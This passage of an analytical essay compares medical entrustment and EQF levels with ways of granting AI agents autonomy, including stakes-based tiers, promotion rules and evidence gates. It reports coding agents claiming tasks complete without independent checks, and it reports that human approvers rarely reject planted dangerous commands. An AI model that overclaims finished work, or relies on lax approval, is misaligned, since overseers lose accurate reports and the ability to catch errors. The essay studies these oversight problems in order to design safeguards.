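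*Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, a nationwide study of doctors training as ear, nose and throat specialists, is near the lower end, with differences between trainees accounting for 26.9% of the variation in ratings. Differences in supervisors' strictness accounted for 10.8%, and particular supervisors rating particular trainees unusually high or low accounted for 10.4%. The largest part, 40.1%, was unexplained variation from one encounter to the next. A single rating is therefore weak evidence about a trainee, though an average over many encounters and supervisors is better.

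In *Exploration of validity evidence for core residency entrustable professional activities*, a study of trainee paediatricians in China, differences between trainees explained about 78.5% of the variation in scores. They explained only 5% in *Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education*, which tested an assessment form for trainee pathologists examining tissue during operations. Supervisors judged these trainees ready to work independently in 56 of 73 cases, and the average score was 4.72 out of 5. When nearly everyone scores close to full marks, there is little variation for differences in ability to explain.

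The mix of trainees matters too. *Avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that for the Ottawa Clinic Assessment Tool, used in internal medicine, stage of training explained 24% of the variation in ratings, while differences between trainees at the same stage explained only 6%. Variation between forms for the same trainee accounted for another 32%. The tool can tell beginners from senior trainees, but a supervisor can already look up a trainee's stage. It is much less useful for deciding which of two third-year doctors should work alone. Its overall reliability coefficient was 0.61, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable scores.

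Some of these results also raise doubts about rating each activity separately. In the ear, nose and throat study, only 2.0% of the variation came from individual trainees being better at some activities than others. In the Chinese study, scores for different activities were strongly correlated, with a median of 0.76 across 105 pairs. The activities within a specialty may require much the same skills. Or supervisors may form a general opinion of a trainee and apply it to every activity, in which case the separate levels are less specific than they look.

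Some evidence supports the method. Ten Cate and Chen cite work by Crossley, Weller and their colleagues suggesting that clinicians give more reliable ratings when asked whether they would entrust an activity to the trainee. This makes sense, because they already have to answer that question at work.

Several supervisors could consistently agree that a trainee is ready and all be wrong. An analysis of ratings cannot show that their decisions are valid. That would require following trainees after supervision is reduced and comparing their patients' outcomes.

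### Applying entrustment to AI tools

*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan, ten Cate and colleagues, 2025) proposes that educators in the health professions decide in a similar way what to delegate to AI tools, such as screening medical school applications or appraising the feedback that teachers give. Educators would start with a defined task and judge the tool on ability (accurate performance), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). They would then use an entrustment scale designed for AI to decide the tool's role. Gin and colleagues worry that commercial motives will otherwise determine how AI enters medical education.

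Whether a tool may work unsupervised depends on more than its own qualities. The conference paper *AI, Automation Bias, and Social Accountability in Medical Education* quotes Gin and colleagues, who add the context of use, the user's accountability, and the relationship between the AI, its developers and its users. A university could therefore approve a program for suggesting improvements to feedback but not for grading students.

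Ability, integrity and benevolence come from a general model of trust in organisations that Mayer and colleagues published in 1995. That model does not include humility, which the 2024 chapter on trust, also led by Gin, treats as the quality that distinguishes trust in trainees from trust in general. Honesty about uncertainty might count as integrity, but a tool can report low confidence truthfully and still carry on. This matters much more when the tool is an agent that acts on its conclusions before a person reads them, because the person who could intervene may not know that there is a problem.

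The proposal is conceptual and does not test whether two educators would give the same tool the same level, whether tools at higher levels would make fewer serious mistakes, or how long a rating would remain accurate. It also concerns education, not treatment, so it does not cover uses such as Utah's AI prescription pilot.

*SCALES-AI*, a later framework for teaching in emergency medicine, has a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is full autonomy for low-stakes tasks. Users re-evaluate a tool when its model, prompts or source material change, or when its performance drifts. The framework includes a template for comparing independent ratings, so institutions can check whether their raters agree.

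*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) also numbers its levels from 0 to 5, but orders them by how much harm an unreviewed error would do. Level 0 covers functions that AI should not perform, such as grading without review. Level 1 is clerical help. Level 5 is support for serious decisions about learners, and it requires local validation, audit trails and a right of appeal. Requirements for human oversight therefore become stricter as the levels rise, whereas on ten Cate's scale supervision decreases. A level 5 rating does not show that a tool can be trusted with anything like the independence of a level 5 doctor.

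Patil and colleagues still list as an open question how much autonomy agents can safely have in educational tasks. They also identify a basic weakness in the analogy, which is that trainees learn from a supervisor's corrections and remain accountable for what they do, while an AI system does neither and may get worse without warning when its developer updates the model. They think institutions have to keep checking a tool after approving it.

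### The EQF and entrustment compared

Both systems use numbered levels and refer to supervision, but they answer different questions:

| | EQF | Entrustment |
|---|---|---|
| What has a level? | A type of qualification | The supervision a particular trainee needs for an activity |
| Who decides? | National authorities | A supervisor for the case at hand; often a committee for lasting permission |
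| For which task? | No particular task | One defined activity, with stated limits |
| What does the decision change? | How easily people can compare the qualification with others | How closely a supervisor watches |
| Can it be withdrawn? | Not because one holder's skills have declined | Yes, by a supervisor on the day or through an expiry date |

An expiry date is a partial exception to the last row. The Council of the European Union includes it among the details that countries can publish about a qualification, but the field is optional and applies only "if relevant". Publishing a date does not involve checking whether holders can still do the work.

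A supervisor who entrusts a doctor with an activity can resume supervision at any moment, but lasting permission is harder to take away. Ten Cate and Taylor recommend giving permission an expiry date because skills fade without practice. Some activities need practice every week or month, while for others a gap of a few years may not be critical. A doctor whose permission has lapsed can give up the activity or work under supervision until colleagues trust them again. A training programme cannot enforce the expiry date once the doctor has left, so a regulator or another body would have to.

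The EQF has the advantage when people move, because its levels are meant to be comparable across borders, whereas a supervisor's trust depends partly on where the trainee earned it. Ten Cate and Taylor want hospitals to recognise each other's entrustment decisions, but they expect a period of adjustment. A doctor may handle complicated births unsupervised in a general hospital and need level 2 or 3 supervision again after moving to a specialist centre where every case is highly complex. For one doctor, this takes some of a senior colleague's time. A company that installs the same AI agent in fifty branches would have to decide whether to repeat the process in each one.

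## Should an AI agent's autonomy rise with its competence?

Supervisors let a trainee doctor do more alone as the trainee shows more competence. Designers of autonomy scales for AI disagree about whether to treat agents the same way. Some pair each level of autonomy with the ability a system needs to reach it, while others argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy regardless of its ability. Both views are partly right. Low competence is usually a good reason to withhold autonomy, but high competence alone does not justify it, because the harm an error could do also matters.

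### Pairing autonomy with ability

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) made an influential attempt to pair autonomy with competence. Their main aim was to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They grade performance against adults who have the relevant skill. An "emerging" system is roughly at the level of an unskilled person, a "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one beats everybody. They also separate narrow systems, which do a limited set of tasks, from general ones.

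They then define six levels of autonomy, starting at 0 for work without AI, and predict which abilities are likely to "unlock" each of the others:

| Autonomy level | What the AI does | Ability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Automates small parts of a task that a person fully controls | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | Takes a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI |
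| 3. Collaborator | Shares goals and tasks with a person as an equal | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | Leads the work, with human guidance and feedback | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | Works fully autonomously | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

The table is based on the plausible idea that a system leading a piece of work has to be good at more of it than one that only checks the spelling. Morris and colleagues add that the top three levels may work well only if the system also has certain metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to ask a person for help. This ability is close to the humility that clinicians look for in trainees.

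Autonomy is less closely tied to competence than the table suggests. People need not use an autonomy level just because a system's competence has unlocked it. Morris and colleagues expect people to keep choosing lower levels for some purposes, and give the example of a learner driver, who needs a car that does not drive itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, also treats their autonomy scale as a separate dimension, one that describes how people and a system interact and has no bearing on which AGI level the system has reached.

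The pairing has problems even as a loose guide. A percentile compares a system with people and doesn't measure how often the system is right. On a task that most skilled adults fail, a system could beat 90% of them and still be wrong half the time. The table also lists no narrow system that could unlock the top level, although fully self-driving cars will probably count as narrow AI, according to the paper.

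Developers have not waited for the predicted abilities either. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI and considered the top autonomy level still locked. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents on the market at the end of 2025, including web-browsing agents that carry out a whole task with little or no opportunity for the user to intervene. This shows that companies can release a highly autonomous agent at almost any level of ability, but it doesn't refute the pairing of autonomy with ability, which is about when such systems will succeed.

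### One agent at five levels

Feng and colleagues use one example to argue that autonomy should be treated separately from ability. They imagine an agent that can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents. A user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022. They vary only the user's role, keeping the model, tools, computer and request the same.

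At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts working on the data. It takes no action until the user requests or approves it.

At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, then assigns the reading to the agent and keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent runs into a paywall, it reports the problem, and the user decides to skip the article. The user can take over any part of the agent's work at any time.

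At level 3, the user is a consultant (in the Morris table, the AI is). The agent plans the project and does most of the work, but asks the user which parts of the literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but can't take over.

At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan without asking for opinions on it, chooses its own datasets, and goes back to the user only when it needs something like a password or a signature. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual, bullet-pointed format, which the user can accept or reject. A level 3 agent might instead ask what the user wants from the report.

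At level 5, the user is an observer. The agent turns the request into a finished report without help, changing its plan when it meets an obstacle. The user can read a log of what it is doing, but can control it only with an emergency off switch.

The agent is identical in all five versions, so its ability cannot explain the differences between them. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision and that strong capabilities are useful at every level.

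Real products seem to follow a similar pattern to the imaginary example. Staufer and colleagues, including Feng, applied the same five levels to their 30 agents. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, yet they range from level 1 to level 5. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent works at levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents that also runs on OpenAI models, works at levels 1 to 3 while a company sets up an agent and at level 5 once the agent responds to automatic triggers. This is weaker evidence than the imaginary case, because real products also differ in their tools and surrounding software, which affect what they can do.

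The scale is also flawed because it combines how often an agent asks for input with whether the user can step in, and these can vary separately. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Someone who approves nothing in advance but watches closely and often intervenes fits neither the approver nor the observer role.

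### Does the separation hold?

The argument for separating autonomy from competence is that developers can require a very capable agent to ask before acting, and that a less capable agent can safely work alone on a narrow task.

The claim about capable agents is true of the software, but asking for permission protects people only if somebody reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic ran the experiment to support making that check the default, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Even so,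 an agent classified as level 4 could operate close to level 5 if its approver accepts every request.

The claim about weaker agents is better supported. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator and works through large numbers of sums in the background, unsupervised. It has few abilities and a great deal of autonomy, but there is little reason to worry about it.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated several older systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, including autonomy, the complexity of the goals a system can pursue, and generality (the range of tasks it can do). Waymo's driverless car and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both scored 4 for goal complexity. The car scored 2 for generality and 4 for autonomy, while Claude scored 3 for both. Waymo could give its car more autonomy because it had made the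 car good at one job.

Neither claim shows that competence is irrelevant. If an agent restores the wrong data in one repair out of three, its developers could still design it to run unsupervised, but they would be foolish to do so on any data that matters. Competence at a task can therefore limit how much autonomy an agent should have without determining the exact level. Feng and colleagues come close to accepting this. They propose certificates that state the maximum autonomy for an agent with given capabilities in a given environment. They also propose testing how little user involvement an agent needs to pass, which is partly a measure of competence.

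In ExxonMobil's procedure, Zheng and colleagues use a system's capability rating to set the highest level of permission that reviewers may consider. The reviewers then assess the risk and choose that level or a lower one. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the company should redesign the system before using it. Both of the company's published examples ended up one level below their maximum, although Zheng and colleagues say that a system can run at its maximum when people understand the risks and manage them well.

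However, their ceiling depends on how sophisticated a system is in general. A simple pattern-recognition model has the lowest capability rating, so it may act only when a person calls on it. But a spam filter is such a model, and it sorts email without anyone calling on it. The calculator agent would presumably face the same restriction. A ceiling based on demonstrated competence at the particular task would avoid this problem, since a spam filter can be very reliable at filtering spam.

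Another view is that an agent's autonomy should be limited however competent it is. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the more autonomous a system is, the more control people cede and the greater the risks. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, cite Ben Shneiderman's view that a system can be both highly automated and under a high degree of human control. The two views may be compatible below the top of the scale, where a well-designed agent can do most of the work while a person can still correct it. At level 5 on the Feng scale, the person has only an off switch, which seems to leave little control.

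### Averages and weakest columns

Anyone who uses competence as a ceiling on autonomy must decide how to treat an agent with uneven abilities. Suppose assessors rate an agent on a scale based on the EQF's three columns and give it 7 for knowledge, 6 for skills, and 3 for reliable independent conduct, which here means keeping to its instructions, noticing when a task is beyond its abilities, and stopping or asking when it should.

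The average of the agent's three ratings is 16 divided by 3, or about 5, a level at which people already supervise others. A weakest-column rule would instead give the agent its lowest rating, 3. Officials applying the EQF's best-fit rule might choose 5 or 6 but would be unlikely to choose 3.

The choice of rule can change which agent gets the most freedom:

| Hypothetical agent | Knowledge | Skills | Independent conduct | Average | Weakest column |
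|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5.3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 1 | 5.7 | 1 |

Averaging the ratings puts C first and B last, while the weakest-column rule reverses the order. Agent C is the most worrying case because it has the highest possible ratings for knowledge and skills and the lowest for conduct, yet its average rounds up to 6. If permission followed the average, a developer could also get an agent more freedom by teaching it more facts, without improving how it behaves when left alone.

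Averaging also has a mathematical weakness. It requires equal steps between levels, and although the EQF's levels are ordered, nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 6 to 7. The weakest-column rule doesn't need equal steps, but it still requires that a 3 for conduct be comparable to a 3 for knowledge, which is doubtful as well.

Best fit is tolerable for diplomas because employers can check the candidate for themselves. The legal text on Europass (2020) calls the EQF levels a "translation device" between qualifications systems. An employer who learns that a foreign certificate is at level 5 can still read the certificate, interview the candidate and watch them closely for the first few months. If the level overstates the candidate's ability to work alone, the employer has several chances to find out before any harm is done.

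A level that grants permission removes those chances. Once agent A is rated level 5 and starts work, its strong knowledge does not help if it carries on with a task it should have stopped. Rating an agent too high is also worse than rating it too low, which wastes some of a supervisor's time. An overrated agent can make mistakes that nobody is there to catch, perhaps in every office where the company has installed it.

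The weakest-column rule becomes harsher as assessors add columns, because each rating is another chance for error. Suppose an agent deserves a 5 in all three columns, but each rating independently has a one-in-four chance of coming out too low. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, so the agent would usually get less autonomy than it deserves. With six columns, the chance rises to 82%. The rule can also hold an agent back for a weakness that is irrelevant to the job, such as when an agent that only renames photographs is restricted because it knows little about tax law.

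A better rule sets a minimum in each column for each kind of task. Renaming photographs might require only a 2 for knowledge but a 4 for conduct, so agent B could do it alone but agents A and C could not. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines levels of AI progress with similar minimums. To reach its top level, a system must match human professionals in every family of tasks and score at least 0.7 for coordinating teams, among other conditions. A system that scored 0.6 for coordination would not qualify, however well it did on everything else. The scale is meant for classifying systems, not for granting permissions, but its minimums would suit permissions better than an average would.

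### Agents that cannot be ranked

Setting minimums for each task also means that nobody has to decide which agent is better overall, a question that may have no answer. Suppose a new agent, D, scores 4 for knowledge, 5 for skills and 6 for conduct. Agent A is ahead in two columns and D in the third. Scores like these form a partial order, in which some pairs can be ranked and others cannot. To rank A against D, someone would have to decide how much knowledge makes up for a given amount of bad conduct, and the answer will depend on the work.

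Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for both goal complexity and generality, and gave the Waymo car a 4 for goal complexity and a 2 for generality. The car can pursue more complicated goals and the chatbot can do more kinds of things, so the scores don't show which is more competent.

Even a clear ranking may be useless for deciding what a system should be allowed to do, because scores for general ability don't measure whether it can do a particular job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at least as good as the car on both dimensions, but nobody would conclude from this that it should be allowed to drive.

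Morris and colleagues expected general systems to have uneven abilities, and suggested that this might make more autonomy possible on the tasks a system does well. Their view is closer to that of Feng and colleagues than it appears from their own table. Uneven abilities also make a single autonomy level for all of an agent's tasks as hard to defend as one for all of a trainee's.

### What is at stake

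The EQF's level descriptions don't cover how much harm a mistake could do or how hard it would be to undo. Some cover how predictable the setting is, but that is a poor substitute. Setting the dose on a hospital infusion pump is a routine task in a predictable setting, yet a mistake can kill the patient. Mistakes hardly matter when someone sorts a box of old photographs, even though the contents are unpredictable.

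Two actions can require the same competence but have very different stakes. Programmers regularly "push" code, which means copying their changes to a shared store. Anthropic points out in its account of auto mode that the same push can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code ends up. If an agent pushes confidential code to the wrong folder in the company's private store, a colleague can move it. If the agent uses the same command to push the code to a public site, strangers may copy it before anyone notices.

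Anthropic grades the agent's actions on a harm scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The automated check focuses on actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

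The stakes can determine whether an agent should work alone, even when its competence stays the same. Suppose an agent gets 98% of its actions right, and a person can review an action for €1. Over 1,000 actions, the agent makes 20 mistakes, and reviewing everything costs €1,000. If each mistake costs €10 to undo, the total is €200, so the company should let the agent work alone. If each mistake is permanent and costs €50,000, the total is €1 million, and review is worthwhile even if the reviewer notices only one mistake in ten, which would save €100,000.

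More generally, reviewing an action is worthwhile when

p × c × L > r

where p is the chance of a mistake, c is the share of mistakes that the reviewer catches, L is the loss from a mistake, and r is the cost of the review. Competence affects p, and stakes affect L. Raising the agent's accuracy from 98% to 99.8% makes p ten times smaller. Moving from the reversible mistake to the permanent one makes L 5,000 times larger. In this example, an improvement in competence that would impress any developer is far too small to offset the change in stakes.

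The formula works only when people can estimate the numbers and are willing to assign a value to the harm. For rare disasters they often can't do either, and a flat prohibition may be wiser. Anthropic, for example, designed its automated check never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside destination.

Reversing a mistake also depends on somebody noticing it. Zheng and colleagues allow ExxonMobil's data-repair agent to act under supervision partly because staff can check its output against an independent record. The company's system for interpreting field reports has no such record, and judging its advice takes an engineer's experience, which is a further reason to keep it advisory. They also warn that reversibility varies with the application. A coding agent's changes can be undone if the repository stores every earlier version, but an agent's commands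 to a chemical plant cannot.

People already seem to consider the stakes when deciding how much autonomy to give agents. Anthropic used Claude to score nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy. Routine system monitoring scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. These are a model's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulations. Less reassuringly, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step of a long task is impractical.

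A rule that uses both competence and stakes could look like this:

| Demonstrated competence at the task | Mistakes are minor and easy to undo | Mistakes are costly but reversible | Mistakes are severe or permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | A person approves each action | The agent only recommends | The agent has no role |
| Reliable on routine cases | The agent acts alone, and a person checks samples | A person approves consequential actions | The agent only recommends |
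| Also reliable on unusual cases, and stops when unsure | The agent acts alone, and a person checks samples | The agent acts alone within limits, and a person can step in | A person approves each action |

Within each column, autonomy never falls as competence rises, and Morris and colleagues are right about this. Along every row, autonomy falls from left to right even though the agent is the same, which supports Feng and colleagues. They similarly suggest level 1 for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. The level in each cell is a matter of judgement, and an organisation with good backups could move some of its tasks to the left. How much evidence should move an agent down a row is a separate problem.

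### One ladder or many?

Using a single general ladder would mean reducing this table to one column and assuming that all of an agent's tasks have similar stakes and need similar abilities. A ladder strict enough for the most dangerous task would require people to constantly approve harmless actions, while one relaxed enough to be convenient would give the agent too much freedom where mistakes are permanent.

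A separate ladder for each kind of task avoids this. Within one kind of task the stakes are roughly constant, so it makes sense for autonomy to rise with competence, as the EQF analogy suggests. The ladders can also have different heights. The top rung might be acting alone for some tasks and making a recommendation for others.

Medicine shows why different kinds of task need different evidence. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of medical language models into four levels. At level 0, a model gives general information, such as what an MRI scan is. At level 1, it extracts and organises facts, such as the medication list in a discharge note. At level 2, it advises on a particular patient, such as whether an MRI is appropriate. At level 3, it drafts the MRI order and queues it for a clinician to sign.

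Each level needs its own kind of test. According to Ye and colleagues, questions from medical licensing exams are useful mainly for levels 0 and 1. Advice on patients also requires evidence that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and preparing orders requires evidence that the agent uses its tools safely and leaves an auditable record. An excellent exam result would therefore justify very little autonomy in ordering scans. The levels are still cumulative, since a model that invents facts at level 0 will also invent them when it gives advice.

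The case for setting a separate autonomy level for each activity may be stronger for AI agents than for doctors. In the study of ear, nose and throat trainees, hardly any of the variation in ratings came from individual trainees being better at some activities than others, so giving each trainee a single level might have lost little information. Doctors who do different difficult procedures have had the same long training, but AI systems have no such common background. Lassiter and Bent cite work on spatial tasks which found that agents trained at one physical scale fail at another, so an agent trained to stitch wounds would be no use for planning a city.

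Having a separate ladder for each kind of task is more work than having a single one. Somebody has to define the kinds of task, test the agent on each, and keep track of which ladder applies at any moment. Keeping track is difficult because a general-purpose agent can change tasks in the middle of a conversation. Staufer and colleagues note that ChatGPT Agent can go from answering a question to acting on a website within the same window, and that users may not realise which requests will have real consequences. A general level could still help a company decide which agents are worth testing, much as an EQF level helps an employer draw up a shortlist.

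Organisations could keep the number of ladders manageable by grouping tasks that need similar skills and have similar stakes. These groups will not always match job titles or departments. An agent that handles a company's bills might have one ladder for paying small invoices from existing suppliers and another for changing a supplier's bank details. Both are routine office work in the same software. But a supplier who is overpaid can usually refund the money, whereas if the agent changes the bank details to a fraudster's, the company may never recover what it pays into that account.

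## How would an agent gain and lose autonomy?

An agent would gain autonomy on one kind of task at a time. People would check its work until the results passed a test, and then an authorized person would approve a higher tier. The agent would drop to a lower tier if its work got worse, or if conditions changed so much that the old results no longer applied. Several designs from 2026 describe parts of this procedure in detail, but they are largely untested.

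### Defining the task and the starting tier

A company whose agent handles its bills would first have to specify the task it is considering. "Handling invoices" is too broad, because it includes changing a supplier's bank details. A narrower task would be paying invoices of up to €500 from suppliers already on file if the amount matches an order. The company should also define in advance what counts as an error, such as paying the wrong amount, paying twice, or paying an invoice that the agent should have referred to a clerk. Otherwise, two clerks checking the same payments could report different error rates.

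Nobody has a record of the agent's work at this point, so the starting tier has to depend on the stakes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) does this for agents that maintain software on Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many servers. It sets the agent's freedom by the type of action and by which copy of the software the action affects:

| Action | Development copy | Staging (rehearsal) copy | Live system |
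|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Alone | Alone | Alone |
| Propose a change | Alone | Alone | Alone, but a person reviews and merges it |
| Make a change | Alone | Alone, and a person is notified | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

Each approval covers one action with its exact settings and then expires, so the agent cannot use it for anything else. These tiers do not change with the agent's record, so they can set its starting level of autonomy but give it no way to gain more. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent could read invoices on its own from its first day, while a clerk still made the payments.

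### Promotion in the Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give an explicit rule for moving up. They grade each of an agent's skills separately, much as ten Cate grades a trainee's activities, and use four tiers:

| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe | Watches a professional's work and produces nothing | Guides the agent |
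| L0, sandbox | Produces isolated drafts | Reviews every draft before it takes effect |
| L1, draft | Produces outputs that are ready to carry out | Approves outputs before they affect anything outside |
| L2, autonomous | Does the task alone under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

To leave the observation tier, the agent needs only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on the correction rate, which Weber and Taneja calculate over a window W of consecutive outputs:

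ρ(W) = outputs in W that needed a human correction ÷ all outputs in W

The agent moves up a tier when it meets these conditions:

- The correction rate in the current window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The current rate is at or below a fixed threshold.
- If the organisation has a validated automatic scorer, a set proportion of the outputs in the window reach an acceptable score.
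- A person has recorded an explicit authorisation.

Suppose the threshold is 3% and a clerk corrects 9, 6, 4 and then 2 invoices in four successive windows of 100. The latest correction rate, 2%, is below both the threshold and the 9% of three windows earlier. If there is no automatic scorer, the agent can move up as soon as somebody authorises it. Weber and Taneja let each organisation choose the threshold and the window size.

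The authorisation matters because a correction rate doesn't show whether the company is willing to answer for the remaining mistakes. Zheng and colleagues define their permission scale by how much accountability an organisation will assume. The person who signs should therefore be able to accept that accountability on the company's behalf, and the record should state the task, the version of the agent and the evidence.

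The software automatically moves a skill to a lower level, without a signature, if the correction rate rises above a second threshold or the inputs become too unlike those the agent has handled before. To regain the higher level, the agent has to pass the whole test again and get a new authorisation. Losing autonomy should be easier than gaining it because overrating an agent is worse than underrating it.

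Other staged schemes are vaguer about what an agent must show. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes that a medical system move from monitoring to recommending and then to limited direct participation as evidence accumulates, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

### What a low correction rate can hide

If the clerk stops reading the invoices and so makes no corrections, the agent's record looks excellent. To detect this, Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks, in which somebody plants known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

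Such checks can also be used to correct the figures. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors, a correction rate of 1% suggests a true error rate of about 1.25%. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, testers rejected only 13.6% of them. At that catch rate, a correction rate of 1% would suggest a true error rate of more than 7%. The adjustment assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones, so crude fakes would overstate the share of real errors that reviewers catch.

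The requirement for improvement has a different flaw. If a skill needs no corrections from the start, its rate is 0% in every window and cannot fall, so the rule as written would keep the agent's best skill at the same tier forever. The requirement is also a weak test of real improvement. Suppose an agent's true correction rate stays at 2% and each window has 100 outputs. The latest window will still have a lower rate than the one three earlier about 40% of the time, purely by chance. The simplest repair is to drop this condition and rely on the threshold, perhaps with a check that the rate has not clearly risen.

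The demotion rule is harder to apply at the autonomous tier, where people step in only for exceptions, because an uncorrected output may not have been reviewed. The correction rate there is meaningful only for outputs that someone has reviewed, preferably a random sample.

Weber and Taneja tested other parts of the system in a pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm. The language model Qwen wrote the answers, and another model, Gemma, scored them on six qualities such as grounding and actionability. The average score rose from 0.717 with plain document retrieval to 0.957 after the system organised a professional's methods and style into reusable material. When the requests moved to a new topic, the score fell to 0.930, and a change of technique brought it back to 0.957.

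The pilot suggests that an automatic scorer can detect some changes in quality. But it covered only one collection of documents, reported no confidence intervals, and measured the answers before any human had validated them. It did not test the promotion rule, so there is no evidence yet that agents promoted this way make fewer mistakes. Both authors work for Pheo, a company in this business, and have an interest in the approach succeeding.

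### Evidence that does not depend on a reviewer

For some tasks, a company can ask for proof that the work succeeded. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes this for coding agents. The system records what an agent does and separates the agent's claims to have finished from independent evidence, such as a test or a successful run of the changed program.

One proposal defines five autonomy levels, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended, and sets an evidence requirement, or gate, for each level above the lowest. An agent may hand back edits without step-by-step approval only if every claim of completion is either verified or flagged as unverified. The proposed target for letting an agent run several sessions that build on each other is that at least 95% of its completion claims are verified. Organisations would grant each level for a class of tasks and withdraw it automatically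 if the measurements got worse, for example after a model upgrade.

Khan and K S, who work at Intel, tried the recording software on 45 real coding sessions from Khan's computer. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended with no independent check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, 42.2% had such a check, far below the 95% target.

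These figures come from one developer and one agent product, but they are a good reason not to promote an agent based on its own reports of finishing its work. They also depend on what counts as a check. An early version of the classifier put the share of unchecked episodes at 42.1%, partly because it missed informal checks such as running a short script.

The prototype detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so it counts a failed test as proof. This is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to use the gates now. It also has no reference set of tasks for certifying agents and no component that enforces the levels. The study therefore measured a problem that the gates are meant to solve but did not test the gates.

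### How many clean cases are enough?

A promotion threshold such as 1% means little without a sample size, because an agent that makes no errors in 20 cases may simply have been lucky. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

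After 250 clean cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.2%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests and calculates that a bound of 1% requires 299 clean cases and a bound of 0.1% about 3,000. To rule out an error rate one-tenth as high, a company needs about ten times as many clean cases.

A rule that demands a perfect run can pass an unreliable agent or fail a reliable one. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases without an error. If the company lets it try five times, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 34%. Any rule that repeats the test after every window, as the Digital Apprentice does, has to account for these extra chances. An agent with a true error rate of only 0.5% would fail its first attempt about 71% of the time.

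The company can allow a few errors if it collects more cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates automated control policies in simulation, reports that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. To show a rate below 1.2% with 95% confidence, the company would need 250 cases with no errors or about 400 with one. It should set the number of cases and allowed errors before it starts, because extending the test whenever an error appears gives a poor agent extra chances to pass.

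*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses statistics to choose which individual answers an agent may release without review. Experts evaluate answers from a pilot, and the method uses their evaluations to test several release rules at once. It then selects the rule that automates the most work while keeping the error rate among released answers below a chosen limit, at a stated confidence level. An invoice agent that was not yet reliable enough for the whole task might then pay simple bills alone while a clerk handled the rest.

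All these calculations depend on assumptions that an office can easily break.

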